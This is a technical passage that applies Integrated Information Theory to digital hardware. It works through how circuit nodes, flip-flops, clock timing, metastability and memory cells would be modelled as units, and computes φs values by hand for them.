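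One reason to treat the node as the unit is that IIT requires an experimenter to be able to set a unit's state. An experimenter makes a transistor conduct by changing the voltage on its gate terminal relative to its source, so setting a transistor means setting a node. The node also holds the charge that lasts from one moment to the next. *Stochastic thermodynamic bounds on logical circuit operation* (2022) models an inverter this way. The output voltage changes as electrons accumulate on a capacitance, and the transistors determine how the electrons flow.

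Treating the node as the unit, rather than the transistor, also avoids two problems with the TPM. The TPM needs a row for every joint state of the units, but the two transistors of an inverter share an input node, so a proper 0 or 1 always turns one on and the other off. To set them independently, an experimenter would have to cut the wire between them, which would make a different circuit. The TPM also requires the units to take their next states independently, but noise on the shared node would affect both transistors at once. If the nodes are the units, the transistors appear in the TPM as the rule by which one node affects another.

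Circuit simulators track the states of both nodes and transistors. *Switch-Level Modeling of MOS Digital Circuits* (Bryant, 1982) describes a simulator in which each node is 0, 1 or X and each transistor is open, closed or unknown. In this simulator, a transistor's state follows from the state of the node that controls it, so it adds no information.

The node is also an imperfect choice, because a voltage change takes time to travel along a wire, so a long wire has a single voltage only approximately. But the node fits IIT's definition of a unit better than the transistor does. This conclusion follows from the definition, not from any published ruling by IIT's developers. Using nodes as units also changes the size of the model. An inverter's two transistors add only one node, its output, and a NAND gate's four transistors add two, the output and the short wire between the n-channel transistors.

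### One cut through the forbidden band

An IIT unit has exactly two states, so every voltage has to count as 0 or 1, including those in the forbidden band, and Bryant's third value, X, can't be used. *Switch-Level Model and Simulator for MOS Digital Systems* defines X as invalid or uninitialised. X would not describe a third condition of the wire anyway, since an uninitialised node has an ordinary voltage that is just missing from the simulation.

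MIT OpenCourseWare rejects a single dividing voltage because a circuit that had to classify voltages close to it would need expensive precision parts. A modeller does not have to build that circuit, but does have to specify in the transition probability matrix (TPM) what happens next when a voltage lies in the band around the dividing voltage, which is difficult.

Suppose the modeller of the 5-volt family puts the cut at 1.4 V, in the middle of the band. To fill in the row for state 0, an experimenter imposes voltages below 1.4 V and records what the next gate does. If all these voltages come up equally often, 43% of the trials (0.6 out of 1.4) fall between 0.8 V and 1.4 V, where the next gate's response is not guaranteed. For state 1, with voltages from 1.4 V to 5 V, the unguaranteed share is 17%. If the next gate is an inverter, the guarantees establish only that state 0 leads to an output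 of 1 with probability between 0.57 and 1.

A particular inverter will have a more definite response. If it switches at 1.2 V, the model counts every input between 1.2 V and 1.4 V as 0, but the inverter responds to it as a 1. These inputs make up 14% of the trials, so the table has 0.86 where the engineer's table has 1. The inverter in this example is deterministic, and the apparent randomness arises because the model divides 0 from 1 at 1.4 V, 0.2 V above the inverter's switching point.

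Moving the cut to that point would remove the error, and even an approximate placement would remove most of it. A contributor to *Forbidden Region*, a thread on an electronics forum, notes that a given part has only a very small range of truly indeterminate inputs, although the range moves with temperature, supply voltage and age. No single cut is right for a node that feeds several gates with different switching points, because a voltage between two of those points acts as a 0 on one gate and a 1 on the other.

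Mixing logic families makes the mismatch worse. A TTL output of 2.4 V is a valid 1, but the high-speed CMOS family in Shelton's table is guaranteed to register a 1 only at 3.5 V or above. The bit on a wire therefore depends partly on what the wire is connected to. The NASA Office of Logic Design's *"TTL Compatible" Inputs in CMOS Devices* warns spacecraft engineers that not all CMOS inputs are compatible with TTL and that they should check the levels in the data sheets.

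### Equal weight on micro states

The 43% figure comes from weighting all voltages equally, but IIT's rule gives equal weight to the micro states that map to 0. The number of micro states that correspond to each voltage depends on what the micro units are.

A toy model shows how much this can matter. Suppose a node has 1,000 sites, each of which either holds an electron or is empty. Its voltage is 0 V when every site is full and rises by 5 mV for each empty site, up to 5 V. Only one arrangement gives 0 V, but an enormous number give voltages near 2.5 V, because there are so many ways to choose which half of the sites are empty. Just below the 1.4 V cut, each voltage level has fewer than 40% as many arrangements as the level above it. If every arrangement below the cut has equal weight, more than 99.9% of the trials for state 0 lie within 50 mV of the cut, deep in the forbidden band.

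Charge in a real wire does not behave like 1,000 independent sites, and a different set of micro units would give different weights. If the micro units were the binary digits of the voltage, equal weight on micro states would mean equal weight on each voltage. A modeller could avoid imposing a voltage in the band by treating the node itself as a micro unit, setting it to 0 by grounding it and to 1 by connecting it to the supply. But an experimenter can also hold the node at 0.6 V, so a two-state node is not the finest unit that anyone can manipulate.

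### A test for the mapping

These weights matter only if voltages with the same binary value have different consequences. We can therefore test whether the next binary state depends only on the present one. For a mapping *g* to pass, any two voltages *v* and *v*′ with *g*(*v*) = *g*(*v*′) must give the same probability that the next state is 1. Mathematicians call this property lumpability. With several nodes, it must hold for every combination of their voltages.

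When a mapping passes the test, the weights don't affect the result, because a weighted average of equal numbers is the same whatever the weights. The experimenter can then use any convenient voltage for each state. To run the test, the experimenter holds the input at a series of voltages on each side of the cut, waits for one update each time, and compares the resulting bits.

IIT does not require macro units to pass this test. Its procedure averages over everything that maps to a macro state, so it produces a table whether or not the mapping passes. In one of Marshall and colleagues' examples, a pair of noisy AND units, the mapping nearly passes because the three joint states that map to 0 have almost the same chance of leading to 1. Under IIT, the mapping to use would be the one that gives the complex the highest φs. This may not be the one that passes, because the latest formula gives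 a fully predictable system a φs of zero.

Without noise, the invented inverter with a cut at 0.5 V passes exactly, because every input below 0.5 V, even 0.49 V, gives an output above 0.5 V. With 2 mV of thermal noise on the input, the result becomes uncertain for inputs within a few millivolts of the cut. Averaged uniformly over inputs from 0 to 0.5 V, the chance of a wrong output is about 0.0016. For inputs below 0.36 V, where the curve is flat, it is practically zero. No physical gate will pass strictly over the whole range, but the failures occur only near the cut.

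### Where the mapping fails

When a node stores a bit as charge, with no transistor holding its voltage in place, knowing the bit may not be enough to predict whether leakage will change it. Take a 1-femtofarad node with a cut at 0.5 V and a constant leakage of one picoampere (10⁻¹² amperes), which lowers the voltage by 1 mV every microsecond. The node takes 500 microseconds to reach the cut if it starts at 1.0 V, but only 100 if it starts at 0.6 V. Both starting voltages count as 1, but after an update of 200 microseconds only the node that started at 1.0 V still does. If all voltages from 0.5 V to 1.0 V have equal weight, the TPM gives a 0.60 chance of staying at 1, even though the leakage is constant. With an update of one nanosecond, the chance of losing the bit is about two in a million.

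Because of leakage, a node's voltage also depends on how long ago it was charged, which the bit does not record. A node charged a moment ago will hold its 1 for longer than one charged 400 microseconds ago, but both are in state 1, so a TPM row cannot distinguish them. Memory chips that store bits as charge avoid the problem by rewriting each bit before it decays. Bryant's simulator could check for charge that a circuit had failed to refresh.

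Slow voltage changes cause a similar error over much shorter times. A node rising towards 1 V through a resistance *R* takes 0.69*RC* to reach 0.5 V from ground, but only 0.18*RC* from 0.4 V. If an update lasts 0.5*RC*, the node that started at 0.4 V changes state and the one that started at ground does not. If all voltages from 0 to 0.5 V are weighted equally, the TPM gives a 0.65 chance of changing state. An update of several *RC* removes this error. However, a flip-flop that captures a voltage in mid-change can stay between its two states for a while, which is called metastability.

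In crosstalk, a changing voltage on one wire shifts the voltage on its neighbour, because the two wires form a small capacitor. Suppose an undriven node has a capacitance of 0.2 femtofarads to its neighbour and 0.8 to ground. When the neighbour rises by 1 V, the node rises by 0.2 V. A node at 0.1 V moves to 0.3 V and remains a 0, but a node at 0.4 V moves to 0.6 V and becomes a 1. In the TPM, the node therefore depends on a unit that it isn't connected to in the circuit diagram. If the voltages that count as 0, from 0 to 0.5 V, are weighted equally, this rise in the neighbour turns 40% of the node's 0s into 1s.

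Capacitance works in both directions, so crosstalk can add a two-way connection between nodes that the logic diagram leaves unconnected. This matters for IIT because φs is zero without paths in both directions. If both wires stay within their noise margins, no bit changes and the extra connection does not appear in the table. Crosstalk also depends on whether the neighbour has just changed, so a table that lists only the neighbour's present bit cannot represent the effect fully.

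Radiation flips bits by depositing charge. Moving a 1-femtofarad node from ground to the 0.5 V cut takes the charge of about 3,100 electrons, while a node already at 0.4 V needs only about 620. In silicon, a passing particle frees one electron for every 3.6 electronvolts it loses, so a loss of about 11,000 electronvolts would move the grounded node to the cut if the node collected all the charge. An alpha particle typically carries several million electronvolts. NASA's engineers had radiation-hardened CMOS parts built for the Galileo mission to deal with such bit flips.

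Radiation adds a tiny chance of a flip to every row of the TPM. Even if each node flipped once a year, far too often for a working computer, the chance per one-nanosecond update would be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷. A particle can also flip two neighbouring nodes together. The TPM multiplies their separate probabilities, which gives a joint flip a chance of about 10⁻³³, but the true chance could be close to that of a single flip. Marshall and colleagues define the micro TPM as one that omits nothing from the causal model, so by their definition a correlation like this means the model is missing a unit, in this case the particle.

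## What the clock does to the time step

A wire takes time to settle at 0 or 1, so a circuit's transition probability matrix (TPM) depends on how long the modeller waits before reading the circuit's state. In a clocked chip, the flip-flops capture the voltages on their input wires once per clock cycle, so one cycle seems like the natural time step. Whether IIT can use that time step depends on what happens inside a flip-flop during the cycle.

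### How two latches make a flip-flop

A latch stores one bit and has a control input that opens or closes it. While a latch is open, its output follows its input. While it is closed, it holds its last value, usually with a loop of two inverters, and ignores its input. A flip-flop of the usual edge-triggered kind consists of two latches in a row. MIT OpenCourseWare compares it to a tollbooth with two gates, where cars leave at a rate set by the openings of the second gate. The clock opens the latches in turn:

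1. While the clock is low, the first latch is open and follows the input. The second is closed and holds the old bit at the output.
2. When the clock rises, the first latch closes and keeps the value that the input had at that moment. The second opens and passes this value to the output.
3. While the clock stays high, the input can change without any effect, because the first latch is closed.
4. When the clock falls, the second latch closes and the first opens again.

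The output therefore changes only right after a rising edge. Timing is more delicate at the falling edge, because the second latch closes as the first opens. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, the value between the two latches may change shortly after that edge, so the first latch must respond slowly enough for the second to finish closing.

### The timing rule

A new bit has to reach the next flip-flop slightly before the clock rises again, by an interval called the setup time. TU Delft (2013) gives the rule as

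*T* ≥ *t*(flip-flop) + *t*(logic) + *t*(setup),

where *T* is the clock period, *t*(flip-flop) is the time a new bit takes to leave its flip-flop and *t*(logic) is the delay along the slowest path through the gates. At 3 GHz, *T* is 333 picoseconds (ps, 10⁻¹² seconds). If the flip-flop takes 40 ps and the setup time is 20 ps, 273 ps remain for the logic, enough for about 27 gates in a row at 10 ps each.

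A bit can also arrive too early. The input must keep its old value for a short hold time after the clock edge, so even the fastest path must take at least that long. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, both conditions apply to every path from one register to another.

When both conditions hold, the register bits at one clock edge and any outside inputs determine the register bits at the next edge. If a path is too slow, a flip-flop may capture a value left over from the previous cycle. The next bit then depends on temperature, supply voltage and the gates' earlier states, none of which are included in a table of register bits.

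### Candidate updates

Albantakis and colleagues assume that a system changes in discrete steps. For a brain, they list updates from minutes down to microseconds as candidates and leave the choice to φs. A chip offers at least four:

| Update | Length at 3 GHz | What the model must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Gate delay | about 10 ps | gates, latches and a clock that changes about every 17 updates |
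| Half a cycle | 167 ps | latches and a clock that changes at every update |
| Clock cycle | 333 ps | flip-flops |
| Instruction | from one cycle to hundreds | the registers and memory that a program uses |

The gate delay comes from *Metastability and Synchronizers* (Ginosar, 2011), which gives two related time constants for a 28-nanometre chip as 10 and 20 ps.

An instruction is a poor candidate for a macro unit's update because instructions vary in length, while the update has a fixed length τ. An addition may take one cycle, and a fetch from main memory may take hundreds. Most processors also work on several instructions at once. IIT does not rule out much longer updates in advance. In *Intrinsic units*, Marshall and colleagues suggest an update of around 30 milliseconds for the brain if its units are minicolumns, small columns of neurons in the cortex. A 3 GHz processor would go through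 90 million clock cycles in that time.

The length of the update also limits which parts of a chip can be units. IIT requires that no unit act on another within a single update, but if an update lasts one clock cycle, a signal may pass through 27 gates during it. An error in one gate then gives the gates after it a wrong input in the same update, so their errors are not independent. With this update, the flip-flops can be units, and the gates appear only in the rules that connect the flip-flops.

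### The clock as the definition of an update

In a cycle-by-cycle model, the clock has no row or column in the TPM because each update is one tick. Hanson and Walker (2019), in *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies*, describe this in terms of automata, which are abstract machines that change state in response to input symbols. They point out that any deterministic TPM describes an automaton with a single input symbol, which stands for the passage of time.

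Hanson and Walker's *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) applies this to a real design, a tollbooth controller built from three JK flip-flops. At each clock tick, a JK flip-flop keeps its bit, resets it to 0, sets it to 1 or flips it, depending on its two non-clock inputs. Hanson and Walker calculated Φ, the older measure, from the eight joint states of the three bits. One version of the controller had feedback between flip-flops and a Φ above zero in every state. They then gave the eight steps of the count different binary labels, so that no bit depended on a later one, and Φ fell to zero. In this second version, the first bit flips at every tick.

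Hanson and Walker argue that nothing below the bits matters to IIT. A circuit made of NAND gates has the same Φ as one made of AND, OR and NOT gates, because the bits follow the same rules in both. Their argument is correct if the flip-flops are the units and each clock tick is one update. A flip-flop that flips at every tick is simple enough to test what happens with other units and updates.

### A flip-flop that inverts itself

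Return to the flip-flop whose output runs through an inverter back to its own input, and let one update last half a clock cycle. The model has three units: the clock C, the first latch M and the second latch S. They follow these rules, where a prime marks the next state:

- C′ = not C
- M′ = not S if C = 0, otherwise M
- S′ = M if C = 1, otherwise S

The inverter is part of M's rule. The calculations for this circuit apply IIT's published rules by hand and do not come from a published analysis. Since every rule is deterministic, the TPM needs only one next state per row:

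| Present C, M, S | Next C, M, S | Does the present state recur? |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | yes |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | no |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | no |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | yes |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | no |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | yes |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1 | yes |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | no |

The circuit repeats four states, 000 → 110 → 011 → 101 → 000, every two clock cycles. From 000, M takes the inverse of S and becomes 1. The clock is now high, so S copies M and also becomes 1. M then takes the inverse of the new S and returns to 0, and S copies M again and returns to 0. The circuit never enters the other four states on its own.

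Reading S only when the clock is low gives 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. If each update spans one clock cycle, the circuit is therefore a single unit that inverts itself. For a single unit, φs is the smallest of its cause and effect values, as Mayner and colleagues define them. The 2023 formula gives this unit a φs of 1, the maximum for one unit. The 2025 cap reduces its φs to 0 because its next state is certain. If a fault spoiled one cycle a year at 3 GHz, the cap would limit φs to about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷.

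### The clock as background

When the time step is half a clock cycle, the clock is a unit in the model, but it cannot belong to a complex with the latches. The clock affects both latches and neither affects the clock, so any set that combines the clock with a latch has a φs of zero. The analyst has to treat the clock as a background unit when assessing M and S.

IIT uses the clock's present state for effects and its inferred earlier state for causes. This clock changes at every update, so if it is low now, it was certainly high before. The effects and causes of the latches therefore follow different rules:

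| Clock now | Set | Effects within the set | Causes within the set | φs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | M | none | M kept its state | 0 |
| 0 | S | S keeps its state | none | 0 |
| 0 | M and S | S affects M, but not the reverse | M affected S, but not the reverse | 0 |
| 1 | M | M keeps its state | none | 0 |
| 1 | S | none | S kept its state | 0 |
| 1 | M and S | M affects S, but not the reverse | S affected M, but not the reverse | 0 |

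In the state 000, the pair's next state is M = 1 and S = 0 with probability 1. Cutting the connection from M to S doesn't change that probability, because S is closed and unaffected by M. The effect value is therefore zero, and so is the pair's φs, which is the smaller of the cause and effect values. S alone has an effect of 1 ibit on itself, but its present state came from M, so it has no cause within itself and its φs is also zero.

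These zeros do not depend on the 2025 cap. Random errors in the latches would not change them either, since noise weakens existing connections but does not add missing ones. By the 2023 formula, the only complex in the model is the clock, with a φs of 1. If the clock stopped while low, the latch S would keep its state from one update to the next, its φs would rise to 1 by the same formula, and it would become a complex.

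The result for single latches also depends on the time step. With updates of 10 ps, the clock keeps the same value for about 17 updates. It must then be modelled with more than one unit, because a deterministic unit that responds only to its own state either changes at every update or never changes again. A ring of 17 inverters would work, since each inverter's output would change every 17 updates and complete a cycle in 340 ps. For most of the low phase, the clock is low at both the current and previous updates, so S keeps its own state on both the cause and effect sides. The 2023 formula then gives S a φs of 1. M has the same value for most of the high phase, and both have a φs of zero in the first update after each edge. The pair has a φs of zero throughout.

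The result that φs is zero for the pair extends to much larger circuits. In an ordinary design with edge-triggered flip-flops, every loop of influence outside a latch passes through at least one flip-flop. At any moment, one of the flip-flop's two latches is closed, and its input has no effect on it. No loop between flip-flops is therefore complete over a single update, however the gates connect them. At this grain, only a latch or a loop inside one could have a positive φs, apart from circuits such as the clock generator.

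In a real flip-flop, the clock reaches the latches' switches through inverters, so both latches may be partly open for about a gate delay after a clock edge, and influence could pass through the whole flip-flop. A model with two-state latches and one clock signal leaves this out.

### Whether a longer update restores the loop

The engineer's loop takes a whole clock cycle to complete, or two half-cycle updates. IIT allows macro units with updates of that length, so the loop might reappear with τ = 2.

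If M and S are separate macro units, influence between the latches runs in one direction at most from any given moment, for every value of τ and every mapping. When the clock is low, the next update overwrites M with the inverse of S, so M's present state has no further effect. When the clock is high, the next update overwrites S. A larger τ cannot recover a state that the circuit has erased. The latches also fail the test for macro units, because each has a φs of zero alone.

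Treating the whole flip-flop as one macro unit works better. Let M and S be its parts, and let its state be the state of S at the end of the window. When predicting a unit's state, IIT's procedure leaves all inputs to that unit's own parts intact. If the clock starts low, M takes the inverse of S and then S copies M, so the macro unit inverts its state with certainty. Larger circuits would regain their loops too. A signal from one flip-flop reaches M in the next during the first update and S during the second, so the last step of its path is inside the receiving unit.

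The engineer's one-unit toggle is not an admissible macro unit of this three-unit model, because a macro unit's parts must together have a φs above zero, and M and S have zero in both phases. Adding the clock as a third part leaves φs at zero, since nothing affects the clock. A finer model, with the gates inside each latch as separate units, has more loops and needs its own test.

### Windows that slide past the clock edges

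Even if the flip-flop passed, its macro state would not update in step with the clock, because the window that defines that state moves forward at every micro update rather than at each clock edge.

In the toggle, a window of two updates can end with the clock low or high. If it ends low, the macro unit inverts itself two updates later. If it ends high, S copies M in the next update and then holds that value. The macro state specifies only the present S, so when an experimenter imposes that state, M is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and so is the next macro state. By the 2023 formula, the macro unit therefore has a φs of 1 when the window ends low and 0 when it ends high.

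IIT is applied to one moment at a time, so M could be taken as the output whenever the clock is high. A single mapping could also use S when the clock is low and M when it is high, and the resulting unit would invert itself in both phases. But that mapping depends on the clock, so the clock would have to be one of the unit's parts. With updates of 10 ps, a window of one cycle has about 33 possible positions, only a few of which match the times when an engineer reads the registers.

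### One clock for every register

A chip's clock feeds all the registers in its area, and they all keep their clock input even though IIT's rules against double counting let only one macro unit have a given background unit in its share.

A background unit in a macro unit's share loses only the inputs from outside the macro unit and its share. A clock that depends only on its own state has no such inputs, so once it is in one register's share, it keeps ticking correctly in the calculation for every register.

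Leaving the clock out of every share has a much larger effect. The procedure then replaces the clock's inputs with random ones, so after the first micro update the clock is high or low with equal probability. If the toggle is treated as one macro unit and the clock starts low, S copies the new M half the time and keeps its old state the other half, so a unit that should always invert itself does so only half the time. Under IIT, the shares are those that give the complex the highest φs, so one of them would include the clock if a positive φs depended on it. If the clock is a ring of inverters, all of them must be in the same share, or the ring loses some of its inputs and stops keeping time.

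With many similar registers, the assignment is arbitrary, because the clock could be assigned to any one of a thousand registers and the macro table would be the same. The register that is assigned the clock has to pass a slightly harder test, since smaller systems inside it may also use the clock as background. IIT lets separate complexes share background units, so they do not have to compete for the clock.

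Many chips also stop the clock in idle blocks to save power. The contents of a register then influence the clock signal that other registers receive, which could complete a loop. The usual circuit passes the control signal through a latch that is open only while the clock is low, and lets the latch's output affect the clock signal only while the clock is high. So influence still can't pass all the way round the loop at any one moment.

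### Chips with several clocks

Large chips have several clock domains, groups of registers that each run on their own clock. A 3 GHz domain has a period of 333 ps and a 2 GHz domain has a period of 500 ps, which is not a whole multiple of 333 ps. IIT can accommodate this because the units of a complex may have different update lengths, as long as each is a whole number of micro updates. A cycle lasts two micro updates in the faster domain and three in the slower one if each micro update is one-sixth of a nanosecond.

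This works only if the ratio between the clocks is exact. Two separate oscillators drift, so no common step matches both for long. Clocks at 1.000 and 1.001 GHz, for example, slip by a whole cycle every microsecond. The modeller then needs a micro update much shorter than either cycle, and the clocks become part of the model again.

Domains exchange data through a handshake. In the design that Ginosar describes, the sender places data on the wires and raises a request signal. The receiver stores the data and returns an acknowledgement, and the sender may change the request only after that. The two domains therefore influence each other over several cycles. Within a single update, the loop between them is still incomplete because it passes through flip-flops in both domains, and each flip-flop has a closed latch.

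### Metastability

A signal from another clock domain can change at any moment, including the moment a flip-flop captures it. The flip-flop's first latch may then close with both its inverters near the middle of their voltage range. This condition is called metastability. Ginosar compares it to a ball balanced on a hilltop, which the slightest disturbance will send down one side or the other.

The two inverters amplify any difference between their voltages, so a starting difference *V*₀ grows as *V*₀e^(*t*/*r*), where *r* is a time constant of the latch. Growing from one microvolt to 0.1 V takes 11.5*r*, or 115 ps if *r* is 10 ps, which is about a third of a cycle at 3 GHz. The probability that the latch still has not settled after a time *t* is e^(−*t*/*r*), which falls quickly but never reaches zero.

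A failure occurs when a latch enters this condition and has not left it by the time the next flip-flop needs the bit. The mean time between failures is

MTBF = e^(*t*/*r*) / (*w* × *f*(clock) × *f*(data)),

where *t* is the time allowed for the decision, *w* is the width of the critical window around the clock edge, and *f*(clock) and *f*(data) are the rates at which the clock ticks and the input changes.

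Ginosar works through the example of a 1 GHz chip with *r* = 10 ps and *w* = 20 ps, whose input changes every ten cycles. The latch enters metastability two million times a second, but with a full cycle to settle, the mean time between failures is 4 × 10²⁹ years. At 3 GHz, with the same latch and an input that still changes every ten cycles, the formula gives only about six months, because a cycle lasts 333 ps instead of 1,000. Designers add more flip-flops in a row to allow more time, and each one delays the signal by another cycle.

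Metastability affects an IIT model even when the chip works properly. After two flip-flops in a row, the output is almost always a clean 0 or 1, but it may arrive either one or two cycles later. A cycle-by-cycle table can represent this uncertain delay as a probability. With the 2025 cap, such uncertainty could allow a positive φs. Mayner and colleagues accept several sources of uncertainty in macro units, including changes in the background and the many micro states behind one macro state.

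The engineer's uncertainty about when the signal will arrive isn't automatically of this kind. IIT calculates effects from the background's actual state, which includes the present phase of the other clock. If the model contains both clocks, most of the uncertainty about arrival times disappears. The rest comes from hardware noise and from voltage differences that the bits do not record.

Two circuits can also read the same metastable signal as different values. Ginosar describes a spacecraft that burned out its power supply in a ground test after two parallel circuits captured the same input and settled on different values. The disagreement put the logic in an inconsistent state that switched on too many units at once. A table with a single bit for the input wire can represent such a disagreement only as independent errors in the receivers.

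### Chips without a clock

Clockless chips coordinate their parts with local handshakes, so a block starts work when its inputs arrive rather than at a clock edge. With no clock cycle to use as the update, the modeller has to start from a gate delay or something shorter. All the latches in a loop can also be open at once, because no global signal closes half of them at a time.

Removing the clock from the toggle shows how much this can matter. Let M always take the inverse of S, and let S always copy M. The pair then goes through 00 → 10 → 11 → 01 → 00, exactly as M and S do in the clocked circuit. A ring of three inverters, with two of them counted together as the copying unit, would behave roughly like this. The φs values are again worked out from the published formulas:

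| φs of M and S together | With the clock | Without the clock |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 formula, no errors | 0 | 2 |
| 2025 formula, no errors | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 formula, each latch wrong 10% of the time | 0 | 0.30 |

Without a clock, the latches M and S affect each other in every update, but with a clock, only one affects the other at a time, and the direction alternates. Someone watching the two latches run without errors could not tell the versions apart, but only the clockless pair can have a positive φs.

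Event-driven chips depart further from a fixed time step, because their units signal only when something happens. Neuromorphic chips, which imitate features of nervous systems, often work this way. In *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, Marshall and colleagues propose analysing a neuromorphic computer next and mention the BrainScaleS platform as a way to run simulations on one.

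The analysis will have to specify how long an update lasts, because φs depends on it. Suppose a unit switches between its two states at random, on average 1,000 times a second. With an update of one nanosecond, the unit almost certainly keeps its state, and the 2025 formula gives it a φs of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶. With an update of 0.36 milliseconds, φs reaches the single-unit maximum of 0.427, if the conditions on macro units permit an update that long.

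## Testing each level: transistor, gate, register, chip

An engineer can describe the same chip as transistors, gates, registers or a single processor, whichever is useful. *Integrated information theory* explains that in IIT the graining that counts is the one with the highest φs, so the analyst does not choose it. A group of parts can be treated as one unit in this comparison only if its φs is above zero and higher than that of any smaller or finer system made from those parts.

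φs is zero unless a path of influence leads from every part of a system to every other, so a circuit's wiring often determines whether φs is zero. The tests below take circuit nodes as the micro units. Unless a source is cited, the results come from applying IIT's published rules by hand, not from a published analysis.

### A single node

A transistor is a poor candidate for a unit because an experimenter can set its state only by setting a circuit node. Whether the transistor conducted a moment ago has no effect of its own on whether it conducts next. A node's state depends on its own past because its charge takes time to change, but this dependence weakens as the update interval gets longer.

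Suppose an inverter is pulling a node up towards a 1 V supply, and the node counts as 0 below 0.5 V and as 1 above it. Let one gate delay be the time the node takes to rise from ground to 0.5 V, and let *y* be the length of the update divided by that delay. If all voltages below 0.5 V have equal weight, a node that starts at 0 reaches 1 within the update with probability 2^*y* − 1, and a node that starts at 1 stays there.

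For a node now at 1, the chance of being at 1 next is therefore 1, and the average over both starting states is 2^(*y* − 1). The effect value is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between them, which is 1 − *y*. If the inverter was already pulling the node up one update earlier, the cause value is the same number multiplied by 2^(−*y*), the probability that the node was at 1 then too. The 2023 formula takes the smaller value:

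φs = 2^(−*y*) × (1 − *y*)

This holds for updates of up to one gate delay. For longer updates φs is zero.

| Update, in gate delays | Chance that a 0 becomes 1 | φs of the node alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.84 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| 1 or more | 1 | 0 |

In an inverter with a gate delay of 10 ps, the output node's state stays almost the same over 0.1 ps. After a full gate delay, the inverter's input alone determines that state. A node that stores charge with no transistor driving it can depend on its past state for hundreds of microseconds.

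The cap that Mayner and colleagues added reduces every value in the last column to zero, because a node at 1 stays there with certainty. Noise would raise the cap slightly. Under the 2023 formula, however, short updates give each node a high φs, and any group of nodes must exceed that value to count as a unit.

### A NAND gate

A NAND gate has four transistors and two nodes of its own; its input nodes belong to the gates that drive them. Two p-channel transistors connect the power supply to the output node, Y, in parallel. Two n-channel transistors connect Y to ground in series, with an internal node, X, between them. Input A controls the n-channel transistor next to Y, and input B controls the one next to ground. Each input also controls one of the p-channel transistors.

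In a logic diagram, influence runs only from the inputs to the output, so a gate that matched the diagram exactly would have a φs of zero and could not be a macro unit. But X and Y exchange charge whenever the transistor between them conducts:

| A | B | Output Y goes to | Internal node X | Charge moves between X and Y? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | keeps its charge | no |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | discharges to ground | no |
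| 1 | 0 | 1 | charges from Y | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | discharges to ground | yes |

When A is 0, neither node affects the other, so the pair's φs is zero. When A is 1, φs depends on the update. If the update gives the gate time to settle, the inputs alone determine Y. The charge X held at the start then has no influence on Y, so φs is again zero.

Over a much shorter update, X and Y can influence each other, but very unevenly. For example, Y might have a capacitance of 1 femtofarad and X a fifth of that. If A rises while B is low and X is at ground, current flows from Y to X until X reaches about 0.5 V. The transistor between them then stops conducting, because its gate terminal is only one threshold voltage above X. Even if the p-channel transistor supplied no charge, Y would fall only from 1 V to 0.9 V, so Y raises X to the cut without its own bit changing. X could change Y's bit only if Y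 started between 0.5 V and 0.6 V.

Here, removing X's influence on Y makes less difference than any other cut. The pair's φs would also have to exceed the φs of each node alone. Marshall and colleagues analysed a square of four units, and its weakly connected pairs failed that test. By the 2023 formula, a NAND gate probably fails it too for short updates, but a firm answer would need a detailed model of the charge on both nodes.

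Adding the input nodes to the group would not help much. A small capacitance between a transistor's gate terminal and the output lets the output affect the input voltage, but an input voltage well away from the threshold stays on the same side of it.

Gate-level diagrams are still usable because a gate does not have to be a macro unit to appear in one. An inverter has a single node, its output, which is a micro unit and needs no test. If the update interval is about one gate delay, a NAND gate also reduces to its output node, since X no longer matters. The simple Boolean units in the computer that Findlay and colleagues analysed can therefore stand for output nodes, and the transistors determine the rules by which those nodes update.

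Larger logic blocks cannot be treated as single units in this way. Four NAND gates can form an XOR gate, but signals pass through their output nodes in only one direction, so the four nodes together have a φs of zero. Under the 2018 rules, Marshall and colleagues could treat a one-way XOR circuit as a single unit, but the 2026 rules do not allow this.

*Life as Plasmas* (2026), which grounds consciousness in physical systems that must sustain themselves, says that under IIT, integrated information in a conventional computer must reach its maximum in individual feed-forward gates. This conflicts with IIT's own result that feed-forward systems have zero integrated information. A gate's output node can have a positive φs through the charge it retains, but only if the update is short, and that φs belongs to the node rather than the gate. The paper's further conclusion, that a brain simulation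 on digital hardware would have integrated information near zero, could still be right for other reasons.

### Two inverters in a loop

The memory cell is the best candidate for a unit above a single node. Two inverters connect its two nodes, and with an update of one gate delay, each node takes the inverse of the other's present state. Cutting either connection makes the receiving node's next state equally likely to be 0 or 1 instead of certain, so the pair has a φs above zero by the 2023 formula. Each node's next state does not depend on its own present state, so each node alone has a φs of zero and the cell meets both conditions.

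Under the 2025 formula, a perfectly reliable cell has a φs of zero and cannot be a unit. If the cell has any chance of error, its two nodes together have a φs above zero, while each node on its own stays at zero. A real cell can therefore be a unit, although its φs is tiny.

The result for the 2023 formula depends on the length of the micro update. In the charging model used for the single node, the pair has a higher φs than either node only when the update is longer than about half a gate delay. With a shorter update, each node depends mostly on its own charge. Combining many short updates into a longer one does not solve this, because when IIT's procedure predicts one macro unit, it randomises the parts of the others after the first micro update. An inverter may need to pull steadily on a node for ten short updates to change it, but only the first update would use the inverter's real state.

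With the 2025 cap, the pair can pass even for short updates. If errors are rare, the cap sets the φs of both the pair and the single node. When errors are independent, an error is about twice as likely in two nodes as in one, so the pair's cap is about twice as high. The influence between the nodes only has to be strong enough that the cap still sets the pair's φs.

The update cannot be much longer than a gate delay either. If an experimenter sets both nodes to 0 and releases them, the loop soon settles with one node at 1 and the other at 0, and noise determines which. Each node has an even chance of ending at 1, so multiplying the probabilities gives a one-in-four chance that both do, but they never do. The table is wrong because the nodes have acted on each other within a single update.

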